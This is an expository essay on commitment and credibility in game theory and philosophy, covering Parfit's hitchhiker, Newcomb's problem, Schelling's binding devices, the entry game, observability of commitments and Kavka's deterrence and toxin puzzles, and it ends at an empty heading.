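# Commitment and credibility when others can predict whether you will keep your word

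## What a commitment is, and what a predictor changes

A commitment is a promise or threat about one's own future action, made to influence what another party does. People promise acts that the other party would welcome, such as payment after delivery, and threaten acts that it would rather avoid, such as a lawsuit. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, treats both together because they share a weakness. When the time comes to carry out a commitment, the other party has already acted, and following through usually means giving something up. An agent who considers only what it can still gain will then often have no reason to follow through. Anyone who can work this out beforehand has no reason to believe the promise or fear the threat.

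A commitment is credible when the other party thinks it is likely enough to be kept that they change what they do. Agents traditionally achieve this by binding themselves (often called "precommitment"), which means removing their other options or making them less attractive, for instance by handing over a deposit. But sometimes the other party is a predictor, meaning they can forecast the later act from the agent's intention, character, program or past. An agent who faces a predictor may need no deposit, provided that the agent really would keep their word. An agent who plans to break their word now risks the predictor foreseeing this.

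### A promise in two steps

A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert, and she promises him $1,000 if he takes her to town. He can take her or drive on. If he takes her, she then chooses whether to pay. Suppose the detour costs him $100 in fuel and time. He gains $900 if he takes her and she pays, loses $100 if he takes her and she doesn't, and breaks even if he drives on. She values the rescue at far more than $1,000.

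Game theorists solve a problem like this by backward induction, which means starting with the last decision. Once the traveller is in town, she is safe whether or not she pays, so paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. If she cares only about money, and no court or reputation backs her promise, she won't pay. The driver can work this out in the desert, so he expects to lose $100 by helping, and he drives on. Both would have preferred that he take her to town and she pay him. Her promise to pay doesn't bring this about, because it doesn't change her reasons once she is in town.

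He does not need to be certain that she will pay. If he thinks she will pay with probability q, the trip is worth 1,000q − 100 dollars to him, so he drives whenever q is above 10%. Her promise is credible in this case if it raises his estimate above 10%.

Threats fail in the same way. A shopkeeper may threaten to sue over a $50 debt when the suit would cost her $500. Once the debtor has refused to pay, suing only adds to her loss, so a debtor who sees this will refuse.

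### The hitchhiker

The driver above knows nothing about the traveller except her incentives. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a case where the driver can also tell when the traveller is lying. Parfit's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he offers a stranger, the only other driver there, a great reward for a lift home. He cannot pay until they arrive. He is transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away any lie. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would break the promise, and the stranger can tell. He spends the night in the desert. If he had been trustworthy, disposed to keep promises even when doing so would be worse for him, he would have had his lift.

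Parfit argued that the traveller cannot simply decide to keep his promise to pay, even though that decision would get him home. The traveller knows that he never does what is worse for him and that paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay. Nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. If he does manage to decide, he must believe that he sometimes acts against his own interest. On this account, whether he gets the lift depends on what sort of person he is, not on a resolution he makes for the occasion.

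Later versions raised the stakes and made the driver skilled at detecting lies. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the traveller is dying, the fare is $1,000 from a cash machine in town, death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky cast the driver as Paul Ekman, a specialist in the fleeting facial movements that reveal dishonesty, and made both parties entirely selfish. The driver wants the fare, so he rescues the traveller only if he expects her to pay in town.

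### Newcomb's problem

A better-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem, has much the same structure but involves no promise. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

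Causal decision theory (CDT), on which a rational agent picks the act whose causal effects from now on have the highest expected value, recommends both boxes, because nothing the agent does now can alter what the opaque one contains. Evidential decision theory (EDT), on which a rational agent picks the act that would be the best news, recommends the opaque box alone, because taking only that box is strong evidence that the million is inside. (Expected value is the average of the possible results, with each weighted by its probability.)

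Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calculated that with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. Both camps know these figures and still disagree. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's comments on the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the puzzle. Eighty-nine of them would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible. Nozick pointed out that people who take both boxes expect to leave with $1,000 and are not trying to outwit the predictor. They think the choice is correct anyway, because taking only the opaque box would have given them $1,000 less, whatever it contained.

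### Keepers and breakers

The comparison of average winnings also applies to the hitchhiker, where it has a simple general form. A keeper is a traveller who would pay in town, and a breaker is one who would not. Let B be the value of rescue to the traveller, compared with staying in the desert, and let c be the payment. Drivers can misjudge travellers, so we also need two probabilities. The hit rate t is the probability that the driver trusts a keeper, and the false-trust rate f is the probability that he trusts a breaker.

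A keeper whom the driver trusts gets the rescue and pays for it, which leaves B − c. A breaker whom he trusts gets B and pays nothing. Travellers whom he turns down get zero. So keepers can expect t(B − c) and breakers can expect fB. Keepers do better when

t(B − c) > fB,

and dividing both sides by tB and rearranging gives

c/B < 1 − f/t.

The left side is the price of keeping one's word as a share of what being trusted is worth. The right side measures how well the driver tells keepers from breakers. If he cannot tell them apart at all, f equals t, the right side is zero, and breakers do better whatever the fare. If he never trusts a breaker, f is zero, and keepers do better whenever the rescue is worth more than the fare.

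Suppose the driver judges both kinds correctly with the same probability p, so that t = p and f = 1 − p. The condition becomes p > B/(2B − c). For a rescue worth $1,000,000 and a fare of $1,000, p has to exceed about 0.50025, barely better than chance. At 51% accuracy, keepers expect $509,490 and breakers expect $490,000. Yudkowsky made the same point without the formula: a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces still matters, provided that the traveller values the change in her chance of survival at more than the fare. The driver must be much more accurate when the rescue is worth less relative to the fare. If the rescue is worth $100 and the fare is $60, p has to exceed about 0.714.

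| Value of rescue (B) | Payment (c) | Hit rate (t) | False-trust rate (f) | Keepers expect | Breakers expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.70 | 0.30 | $699,300 | $300,000 |
| $100 | $60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | $28 | $30 |
| $100 | $60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | $20 | $5 |
| $100 | $60 | 0.95 | 0.50 | $38 | $50 |

Whether a traveller does better by keeping or breaking his word depends on the ratio f/t, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. On an even mix of keepers and breakers, the drivers in the bottom two rows are both right 72.5% of the time. The suspicious driver turns away half of the honest travellers but accepts almost no dishonest ones, so a traveller who meets him does better by keeping his word. The trusting driver accepts nearly every honest traveller and half of the dishonest ones, which makes breaking it the better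 choice.

The threshold in Newcomb's problem is slightly higher. Many of the readers who favoured the opaque box told Gardner that they would take it alone if the predictor's accuracy was at least 0.5005, compared with the hitchhiker's threshold of 0.50025. The thresholds differ because a person who takes both boxes gets the extra $1,000 even when the predictor has foreseen it, whereas a hitchhiker who breaks the promise saves the fare only if the driver has wrongly predicted payment and stopped. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the larger one only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both full, the threshold drops to 0.50025 as well. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the transparent version and the hitchhiker case are equivalent.

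The calculation is different for threats, because keeping a promise costs money when the promise works, while carrying out a threat costs money when the threat fails. Let V be the value of the target's compliance and k the cost of carrying out the threat, and assume that a target complies exactly when he believes the threat. Keepers then expect tV − (1 − t)k and breakers expect fV. The hit rate t now matters in its own right, because a keeper has to carry out every threat that isn't believed, which never happens against a perfect predictor.

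A perfect predictor credits a commitment if and only if the agent would keep it. This is close to a definition, and it means that breakers gain nothing by promising, while keepers gain B − c. The imperfect case is more interesting. An imperfect predictor sometimes credits promises that the agent would break, and keepers still do better than breakers exactly when f/t is below 1 − c/B. If c is much smaller than B, f needs to be only slightly lower than t to meet this condition.

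The formula compares two kinds of agent before the driver has made up his mind. It doesn't show that paying is rational once the traveller is in town. By then the driver has decided, so t and f no longer matter, and the traveller is choosing between B − c and B. One can accept every number in the table and still hold that the traveller should keep her money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position on Newcomb's problem, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box when the time comes. Philosophers disagree about whether that position is stable. The formula also doesn't imply that anyone can choose to be a keeper, and in Parfit's version the stranded man cannot choose this on the spot.

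### Four things a predictor may read

The two rates depend on what evidence the predictor has. The cases above mix four quite different kinds of evidence: a device, an intention, a disposition and a program.

A device is an arrangement that makes breaking one's word impossible or penalizes it. The predictor can ignore the agent's mind and check only that the arrangement works. *Pre-Commitment*, Chris_Leong's reference page on the Alignment Forum, lists public declarations, deposits and rewritten source code as "formal" precommitments. It contrasts them with "effective" precommitment, which is just the fact that in a deterministic world the agent will do one thing and not the other. On this view the two differ only in how easy they are to predict. A commitment earns the predictor's reward only if it is legible to the predictor, and it binds the agent only if the agent follows through. A deposit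 is highly legible because almost anyone can verify a sum of money.

An intention is what the agent currently plans to do, and it is what a lie detector tries to detect. A traveller who sincerely means to pay while in the desert may change her mind when she sees the cash machine in town. She was not lying, so the driver read her correctly, but he still loses his fare. Detecting lies with 99% accuracy therefore means predicting payment with 99% accuracy only if travellers know what they will later do. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly assume this about the travellers who would refuse to pay. Yudkowsky has the driver check for a gap between intention and later action by asking whether the traveller has really thought through what she will do, and whether she is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will think another in the city.

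A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. Topper diagrams Newcomb's problem with the agent's disposition as a common cause of the act and the prediction. The prediction can therefore be accurate even though the act does not influence it, and it can come before the agent has formed any intention. The timing mattered to some of the readers who wrote to Gardner. They would try to settle on one box if the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, but would take both if the forecast came earlier, because their deliberation could then no longer affect it. They assumed that the predictor relied on their intentions, but one that relied on their dispositions could have forecast this policy too and left the box empty. Evidence about dispositions is limited because a tendency is general and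 an act is particular, so a person with a long record of honesty may still break an important promise.

A program is the procedure that turns the agent's information into an act. A predictor with an accurate copy of it can feed the copy a description of the town and see whether the output is payment, without inferring anything from faces or records. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both return 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 though neither affects the other. If the agent is deterministic and the copy is perfect, the prediction always matches the act. Errors in the copy or randomness in the agent make the match less reliable but don't eliminate it. Running the copy also reveals changes of mind that a predictor who reads only intentions can miss. If the agent would reconsider on reaching the cash machine, that reconsideration is part of the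 program, so the copy goes through it too.

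## Binding by changing options and payoffs, from 1956

A traveller who wants a driver to believe that she will pay in town can hand him a watch that is worth $2,000 to her and $500 to him, and offer to buy it back for $1,000 when they arrive. She will pay because she wants the watch, so he can count on the payment even if she is dishonest or hard to read.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the general theory of such arrangements. His central claim was that bargainers can gain power over an opponent by limiting their own freedom to choose. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reviews of the founding text of game theory rather than the book itself. He then drew examples from years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

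Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated this with the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer and that the seller would part with for anything above $15,000. Any price in between is better for both of them than no sale. The buyer can insist that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more rather than lose the house, so she has no reason to give in. Schelling observed that it is easier to prove a true claim than a false one, and advised the buyer to make his claim true by making an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off instead of $3,000 better off. Any forfeit above $4,000 would be enough, since he could never gain more than that by buying at a price above $16,000. The seller can now take $16,000 or keep the house, and she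 does better to sell, so the buyer gains by having made some of his own options worse.

### Schelling's means of commitment

The most drastic way to commit is to destroy an option. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, a second driver who realizes this has to give way. Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, said the first driver has given up the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision. A small force of troops with no escape route commits a country to resist in the same way. These moves do little harm if the other side notices and yields, but they are disastrous if it doesn't.

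A penalty leaves the option in place but makes it less attractive. Schelling's bet is vulnerable because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. If the third party refuses, the seller can threaten to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. The buyer can protect himself by betting with so many people that the seller cannot negotiate with them all.

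Penalties support promises too. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations, and Schelling explained that a company nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money. He also described a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence but can't make the promise believable. Schelling suggested that the prisoner confess to an act that could be used to blackmail him, or commit one in front of the kidnapper. The beneficiary of a promise can safely hold the power to waive the penalty for breaking it, but the target of a threat would waive any penalty for failing to carry it out.

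Delegation gives the later decision to someone with different instructions or motives. A buyer's agent cannot offer more than $16,000 if the board has authorized only that amount and cannot meet again for months. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has to think about its reputation in future accidents. The examples in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) include proposals for "nuclear sharing", which would have given responsibility for retaliation to those most determined to carry it out.

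Reputation can bind an agent because breaking its word would hurt it in later dealings. A union that bargains with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken its position with all the others. This works only if others learn both what the union demanded and what it settled for. When the parties expect no later dealings, they can sometimes create them by dividing one large exchange into many small ones. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to cheat. If they alternate small contributions instead, neither risks more than one contribution at a time, and each would lose the rest of the deal by cheating.

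Finally, a threatener can leave the outcome partly to chance. A threat can be so terrible that nobody believes it, and a nuclear attack over a minor border dispute is the obvious example. The 1960 book has a chapter on threats that leave something to chance, which avoid this problem because nobody has to choose the catastrophe deliberately. A government that would never decide to start a nuclear war can still let a crisis continue, knowing that an accident or a misjudgment might start one. Its opponent has to believe only that the government will tolerate some risk. (Philosophers later treated nuclear deterrence as a puzzle about intention.)

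At about the same time, the economist Robert Strotz studied people who need to bind their later selves. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56) opens with Ulysses asking his crew to tie him to the mast. Suppose someone gives full weight to what she receives today and half weight to anything later. On Monday she prefers $120 on Sunday to $100 on Saturday, since they count as 60 and 50. On Saturday the $100 counts in full, so she takes it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz described two ways of coping. She can precommit, for instance by locking the money away until Sunday, or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Here she is both the person making the commitment and the person predicting whether it will be kept, and she can predict her own behavior well. But knowing that she will take the $100 gives her no reason to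 wait, so the lock helps by removing the option of taking it.

### The entry game

The game theorist Reinhard Selten gave economists a precise test for empty threats in 1965 and refined it in 1975. They needed one because their usual way of analysing games did not rule such threats out. Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that John von Neumann described games as sequences of moves, then reduced them to a single stage at which all players choose complete strategies simultaneously. John Nash proposed looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies such that no player would gain by changing only their own. But when players choose whole strategies at once, one of them can plan a self-defeating move at a point that the game never reaches, and lose nothing by it.

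Consider a firm deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the firm enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war.

| What happens | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets | Incumbent gets, with a penalty of 4 for accommodating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 4 | 4 | 0 |
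| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −2 | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the game has one Nash equilibrium in which the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates, and another in which the incumbent plans to fight any entry and the entrant stays out. In the second, neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. The entrant would lose 2 by entering, and the incumbent gets 10 whatever it plans, because the entrant stays out. But the threat to fight is empty, because if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get 4 by accommodating and 1 by fighting, so it would accommodate.

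Selten's test requires an equilibrium in every subgame, a part of the game that begins at a point where all players know what has happened so far. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if each player would still want to follow their strategy from any such point, including points the players never reach. Only the equilibrium with entry and accommodation passes this test.

Now suppose the incumbent has signed a contract to pay a penalty d if it accommodates. After entry it would get 4 − d from accommodating and 1 from fighting, so it fights whenever d is above 3. The entrant foresees a loss of 2 and stays out. The incumbent gets 10 instead of 4, and it never pays the penalty.

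Schelling's other means would also work here. The incumbent could hand pricing to a manager whose bonus depends on driving rivals out. It could also rely on chance, because the entrant stays out if it thinks the probability of a fight is above two-thirds. A mechanism outside the incumbent's control that started a price war 70% of the time would give the entrant an expected loss of 0.2. If the entrant entered anyway, the incumbent would expect 1.9, compared with 1 if it had bound itself to fight for certain.

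An incumbent that operates in many towns could gain from a reputation for fighting. A fight lowers its payoff by 3 in one town but raises it by 6 in every later town where it scares off an entrant. Selten pointed out in 1978 that this reasoning fails if everybody knows which town is last. The incumbent has no reputation to protect there, so it accommodates. A fight in the second-to-last town therefore cannot influence what happens in the last, so the incumbent accommodates there too, and the same argument applies to each earlier town. Selten called this the chain-store paradox, and admitted that he would still expect a real incumbent to fight in the early towns.

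The penalty gives the incumbent a new reason to fight. To forecast what will happen, the entrant has to know that the penalty exists and is larger than 3. It can ignore whether the incumbent's managers are vindictive or take pride in keeping their word, because managers who would otherwise break their word would fight too. Similarly, a driver who holds a valuable enough deposit will be paid whether or not the traveller is the kind who keeps his word, so he doesn't need a lie detector to find out.

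Schelling knew that a person's character could sometimes make a commitment credible too. He wrote that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot, and that clever negotiators find it hard to seem as obstinate as people who really are. But most of his essay concerns incentives that the other side can inspect.

### When the other side may not see the device

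Schelling warned that a commitment needlessly gives up flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the second mover's observation of the first move can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

A small change to the entry game shows how this can happen. Suppose the penalty contract costs the incumbent 1 to set up, and the entrant's inspection correctly reports whether the contract exists 99% of the time. If inspection were perfect, the incumbent would buy the contract, since it would end up with 9 rather than 4. Now suppose inspection is imperfect and both firms are certain that the incumbent will buy. If the entrant's inspection finds no contract, the entrant will conclude that the inspection was wrong and stay out anyway. The incumbent can then skip the contract and save 1, so buying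 with certainty cannot be part of an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomizes, the incumbent buys no contract and the entrant always enters. The incumbent gets 4, the same as if the entrant could observe nothing.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomization. They showed that the game Bagwell analysed always has a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomize, with an outcome close to the original when the noise is small. In such an equilibrium of the entry game, the incumbent buys the contract about 99.5% of the time. The entrant stays out if it finds a contract, and enters about 17% of the time if it doesn't. When the inspection finds nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that it missed a contract and a one-third chance that there is none, so entering and staying out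 are equally attractive to the entrant. The 17% risk of entry is just large enough that the incumbent gains nothing on average by saving the setup cost. The incumbent expects about 8.98, almost all of the 9 it would get with perfect inspection.

Bagwell's argument holds only if the entrant is so sure of what the incumbent has done that no evidence could change its mind. A half-percent chance that the incumbent has skipped the contract is enough to make the inspection informative again. People in the laboratory also seem to respond to what they observe. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment that varied the signal quality across four versions of a game like Bagwell's example. The behaviour of experienced players did not support his result.

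Observation can also fail because it costs something. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games a small cost of looking has the same effect on payoffs as making the first move unobservable. An entrant that is certain that the incumbent has a contract won't pay to check, and an incumbent that expects no check won't buy the contract. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation is Endogenous*, lets the second mover choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. An agent who relies on a commitment device would still be wise to make it free to inspect.

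### Hidden commitment power

The other party may see the device and still not know how strongly it binds. A $5,000 forfeit means little to a buyer who is secretly rich. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a one-time deal in which a principal offers a contract, an agent acts on it, and the principal then either honours the contract or takes a default option. Her commitment power is greater when the default option is less attractive, and only she knows how attractive it is.

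Li's main example is a loan. An issuer offers an interest rate r, and an investor chooses an amount i to lend, which costs him i + i²/2. The issuer's project turns the money into 2i, and she owes i(1 + r). If she doesn't pay, a court takes her endowment θ, the property she already owns, and gives it to the investor. She therefore repays only if the debt is no larger than θ.

Suppose first that the investor knows θ. Because he can see the issuer's commitment power, it is valuable to her. If he expects repayment, he gains ri − i²/2, which is greatest when i = r. The issuer then keeps i − ri, or r − r², so her ideal rate is 0.5, at which she would owe 0.75. An issuer with at least 0.75 to lose can offer this rate credibly and earns 0.25. One with an endowment of 0.1 can credibly offer only about 0.092 and earns about 0.083.

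Now suppose that 80% of issuers have an endowment of 0.75, the rest have 0.1, and the investor cannot tell them apart. The richer issuers cannot keep the 0.5 rate for themselves, because the poorer ones would copy it and default. Both kinds could offer 0.5 if the investor lends only 0.2 to allow for the defaults. Richer issuers then repay the debt of 0.3 and keep 0.1, while poorer ones give up their endowment and keep 0.3. Everyone, including the investor, does better than if all issuers had borrowed on a poor issuer's terms. This is an equilibrium if the investor assumes that any unexpected offer comes from a poor issuer.

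Li rules out that assumption with the Intuitive Criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. After an unexpected offer, the investor must give no weight to any type of issuer that would lose by making it, whatever the investor believed, as long as another type could gain. If an issuer makes an offer just below 0.2 and the investor is sure of repayment, he lends just under 0.2. A richer issuer would then earn about 0.16 instead of 0.1. A poorer issuer would still default, and would get slightly less than her current 0.3 because the loan is slightly smaller. Only a richer issuer could gain from this offer, so the investor must expect repayment. The richer issuers therefore switch to it, and the shared deal at 0.5 breaks down.

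But they cannot settle at the lower rate. With the old deal gone, poorer issuers no longer have 0.3 to lose, so they would copy the new offer too. In the only remaining outcome, every issuer offers 0.092 and earns 0.083.

Li's main theorem generalizes this. It concerns perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which players act optimally at each point given their beliefs and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule where it applies. In every such equilibrium that survives the Intuitive Criterion, each type of principal earns what the type with the least commitment power would earn if the agent knew her type, and offers a contract that this weakest type would offer. The proportion of weak types makes no difference, so one poor issuer in a thousand has the same effect as one in five.

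The theorem assumes that the principal always wants more from the agent but is tempted to renege when he does a lot for her, and that the prospect of reneging weakens his incentive to act. It also assumes that principals differ only in their default options, and that contracts cost more to honour when they motivate the agent more strongly. The more technical assumptions are that the agent's payoffs are concave, contracts can be ranked on a single scale of the incentives they provide, nobody reneges at the agent's lowest action, and the agent is indifferent between honouring and reneging whenever the principal is. Li relaxes the last assumption to cover defaults that destroy value, such as a government agency paying a fine that compensates nobody. The result then holds for equilibria in which the agent doesn't randomize. In another extension, the agent can refuse to deal, and the whole market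 shuts down if the weakest type's terms are worse for her than no deal.

Public information about the principal helps in this model only if it sometimes rules out the weakest type completely. A credit rating therefore gives each issuer the terms that suit the weakest issuer with the same grade. The hitchhiker's driver, by contrast, could make honesty worthwhile by reading faces slightly better than chance. One reason for the difference is that the driver either stops or doesn't, so a traveller who plans to cheat loses nothing by copying an honest traveller's offer of a lower fare, and the offer doesn't reveal who is honest. Li's investor responds to a lower rate by lending slightly less, which hurts only those who plan to default.

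The theorem applies to strangers who deal once, and it depends heavily on the Intuitive Criterion. Without that restriction, the shared deal at 0.5 survives, and all parties prefer it. Li also notes that in earlier models of repeated relationships, private information about commitment did affect the contract. Still, the theorem shows that a large penalty may earn no more trust than a small one if the other party cannot tell them apart.

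### Commitments between states

Sometimes the other party doubts both what an agent wants and whether any penalty could restrain it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider whether the United States could reassure rivals who fear that powerful AI would let it threaten their survival, and who might attack first to prevent this. They distinguish showing what the country would want to do from changing what it would have reason, or be able, to do. Spending money in advance reveals little about intentions, because an aggressive state would also spend it to avoid being attacked and then exploit its advantage later. A penalty for breaking the promise changes the later choice only if it exceeds what an aggressive state expects to gain from dominance, just as the incumbent's penalty had to exceed 3. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful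 AI had made far richer. The strongest alternative, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee", removes the option altogether, for example by building AI systems that reliably refuse to help threaten a rival's survival. Developers don't yet know how to make refusals that reliable, and rivals would also need to verify that no secret systems exist without the restriction. Patell and Guest think weaker measures in combination might be enough if rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the United States would use it against them.

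## Deterrence and the toxin puzzle, 1978 to 1984

A penalty or a deposit makes a threat credible because the other party can inspect the arrangement. If an agent has no such device and the other party tries to find out what the agent intends, the threat will work only if the agent intends to carry it out. A rational agent may find it hard to form that intention.

### A threat not worth carrying out

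In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a superpower that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It is confident that the threat will work if it intends to retaliate, but fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. The superpower therefore has excellent reasons to intend to retaliate but conclusive reasons not to carry out that intention.

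Kavka was mainly interested in the moral puzzle that it might be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. But a purely self-interested agent can face the same problem. In his example, a small country may deter a larger one from invading if it is disposed to resist, even when resistance would be suicidal. Suppose the small country would lose 60 by surrendering to an invasion and 100 by resisting. The larger country will invade with probability 50% if it expects surrender and 5% if it expects resistance. The small country's expected loss is therefore 30 if it is disposed to surrender and only 5 if it is disposed to resist. Once an invasion has begun, though, it would lose 40 more by resisting than by surrendering. It would do best, with an expected loss of 3, if it could intend to resist and then surrender when invaded.

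Kavka admitted that bluffing usually has a good chance of success, so few real cases fit his description. A bluff is likely to fail if the defender is a poor liar or a group that has to decide collectively, or if the opponent is shrewd and knows the defender well. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), David Lewis accepted the puzzle as philosophy but thought it had nothing to do with actual American nuclear policy. He pointed out that a defender might also make retaliation automatic, make its opponent fear uncontrolled rage, or leave the opponent unsure what would happen.

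Where none of these alternatives is good enough, the defender needs the real intention. Kavka argued that a rational agent's intentions follow her view of the reasons for and against the act, so if she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, she can't rationally intend to retaliate. She can pledge to do it, but this is only an attempt to form the intention. Perhaps a few exceptional people can dispose themselves to retaliate just by pledging, but Kavka thought this disposition would not be a rational intention, because it would not come from their view of the reasons for retaliating. The agent in his argument is morally good as well as rational, but the same reasoning applies to a selfish agent whose reasons against retaliating are prudential.

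Kavka accepted that the disposition is rational in one sense, because having it serves her aims. But he said it is irrational in another, equally important sense, because it disposes her to act against her own judgment. He explained the conflict by noting that an intention is both the end of one act, forming the intention, and the start of another, carrying it out. Usually both acts are worth doing or neither is, but here only forming the intention is.

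A vengeful leader can easily form the intention to retaliate, because he wants to punish the attacker however much this harms other people. A leader without this motive could try to acquire it. Strategists had already suggested giving control of retaliation to people who were eager to punish, or to a machine. Kavka added that the leader could give control to his own future self, by entering a re-education programme in the hope of becoming someone who would retaliate. A lazy but ambitious student does something similar when he enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. If the programme works, the leader will have bound himself after all by changing his character, and the opponent's spies will find a real intention.

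Lewis considered the objection that retaliating might be rational after all. To implant the intention to retaliate in himself, the leader has to implant some desire that would move him to do it, and retaliating would then satisfy that desire. Lewis replied that if the new desire clashed with everything else the leader wanted, retaliating would be rational only in a minimal sense.

### A million dollars for an intention

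An intention to retaliate is conditional, and if it works, the occasion for acting on it never comes. Kavka (1983) showed in *The Toxin Puzzle* that the difficulty of forming such an intention also arises for unconditional intentions.

A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and she has no doubt that the scanner works. The money would be in her account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, hours before the time for drinking, and the contract leaves her free to change her mind after she is paid.

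At first she expects to take the money and leave the toxin alone. But if she still expects this at midnight, the scanner will detect no intention to drink. She then considers drinking it, since $1 million is worth a day of illness. But drinking can't be necessary, because by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and nothing she does then can change that. So she decides to intend tonight to drink the toxin, and to change her mind after midnight.

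This plan is self-defeating because intending to drink means having settled on drinking, and she has settled on not drinking. Kavka wrote that at most she intends to intend to drink. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, reports the philosopher David Gauthier's point that a person can intend to drink and later change her mind, but she cannot coherently plan to go back on an intention she now has.

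Her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that she give herself a separate reason to drink the toxin. She could sign a contract to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink it, promise someone who would never release her that she will, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Any of these would make it sensible to drink in the afternoon, so she could easily intend at midnight to do so. She would be using one of Schelling's devices, and the puzzle would disappear. Kavka therefore has the billionaire's contract forbid such arrangements.

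The contract also rules out hypnosis and forgetting. A hypnotist could implant the intention, which would take the decision away from her much as delegation does. If she could make herself forget that the payment doesn't depend on drinking, she would drink in order to be paid. Either method would keep her from deciding in the afternoon with her present motives and knowledge. Both are therefore forms of binding too, although they act on her mind rather than her payoffs.

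She makes one more attempt, inspired by Newcomb's problem. If earlier recipients of the offer had won when they drank and lost when they didn't, she might persuade herself that she had to drink to win. But her nephew, a private investigator, discovers that she is the first person to receive the offer. As midnight approaches, she is muttering "I will drink that toxin" over and over.

The first of Kavka's two conclusions is that intentions rest on reasons for the intended act. If intentions were commands that people could give themselves at will, she could simply give the command at midnight. Evidence limits what people can believe, and he thought that reasons for acting limit what they can intend in a similar way. She will have no reason to drink the toxin in the afternoon and a good reason not to, so at midnight she can't intend to drink it, or will at least find it extremely difficult.

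His second conclusion is that a person can have reason to intend an act but no reason to do it. The million-dollar prize gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it. People usually judge an intention both by its effects and by the act it leads to, and here the two standards give different answers. Lewis saw no contradiction in this, because forming an intention today and carrying it out tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be rational and the second irrational.

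### What stops her from intending to drink?

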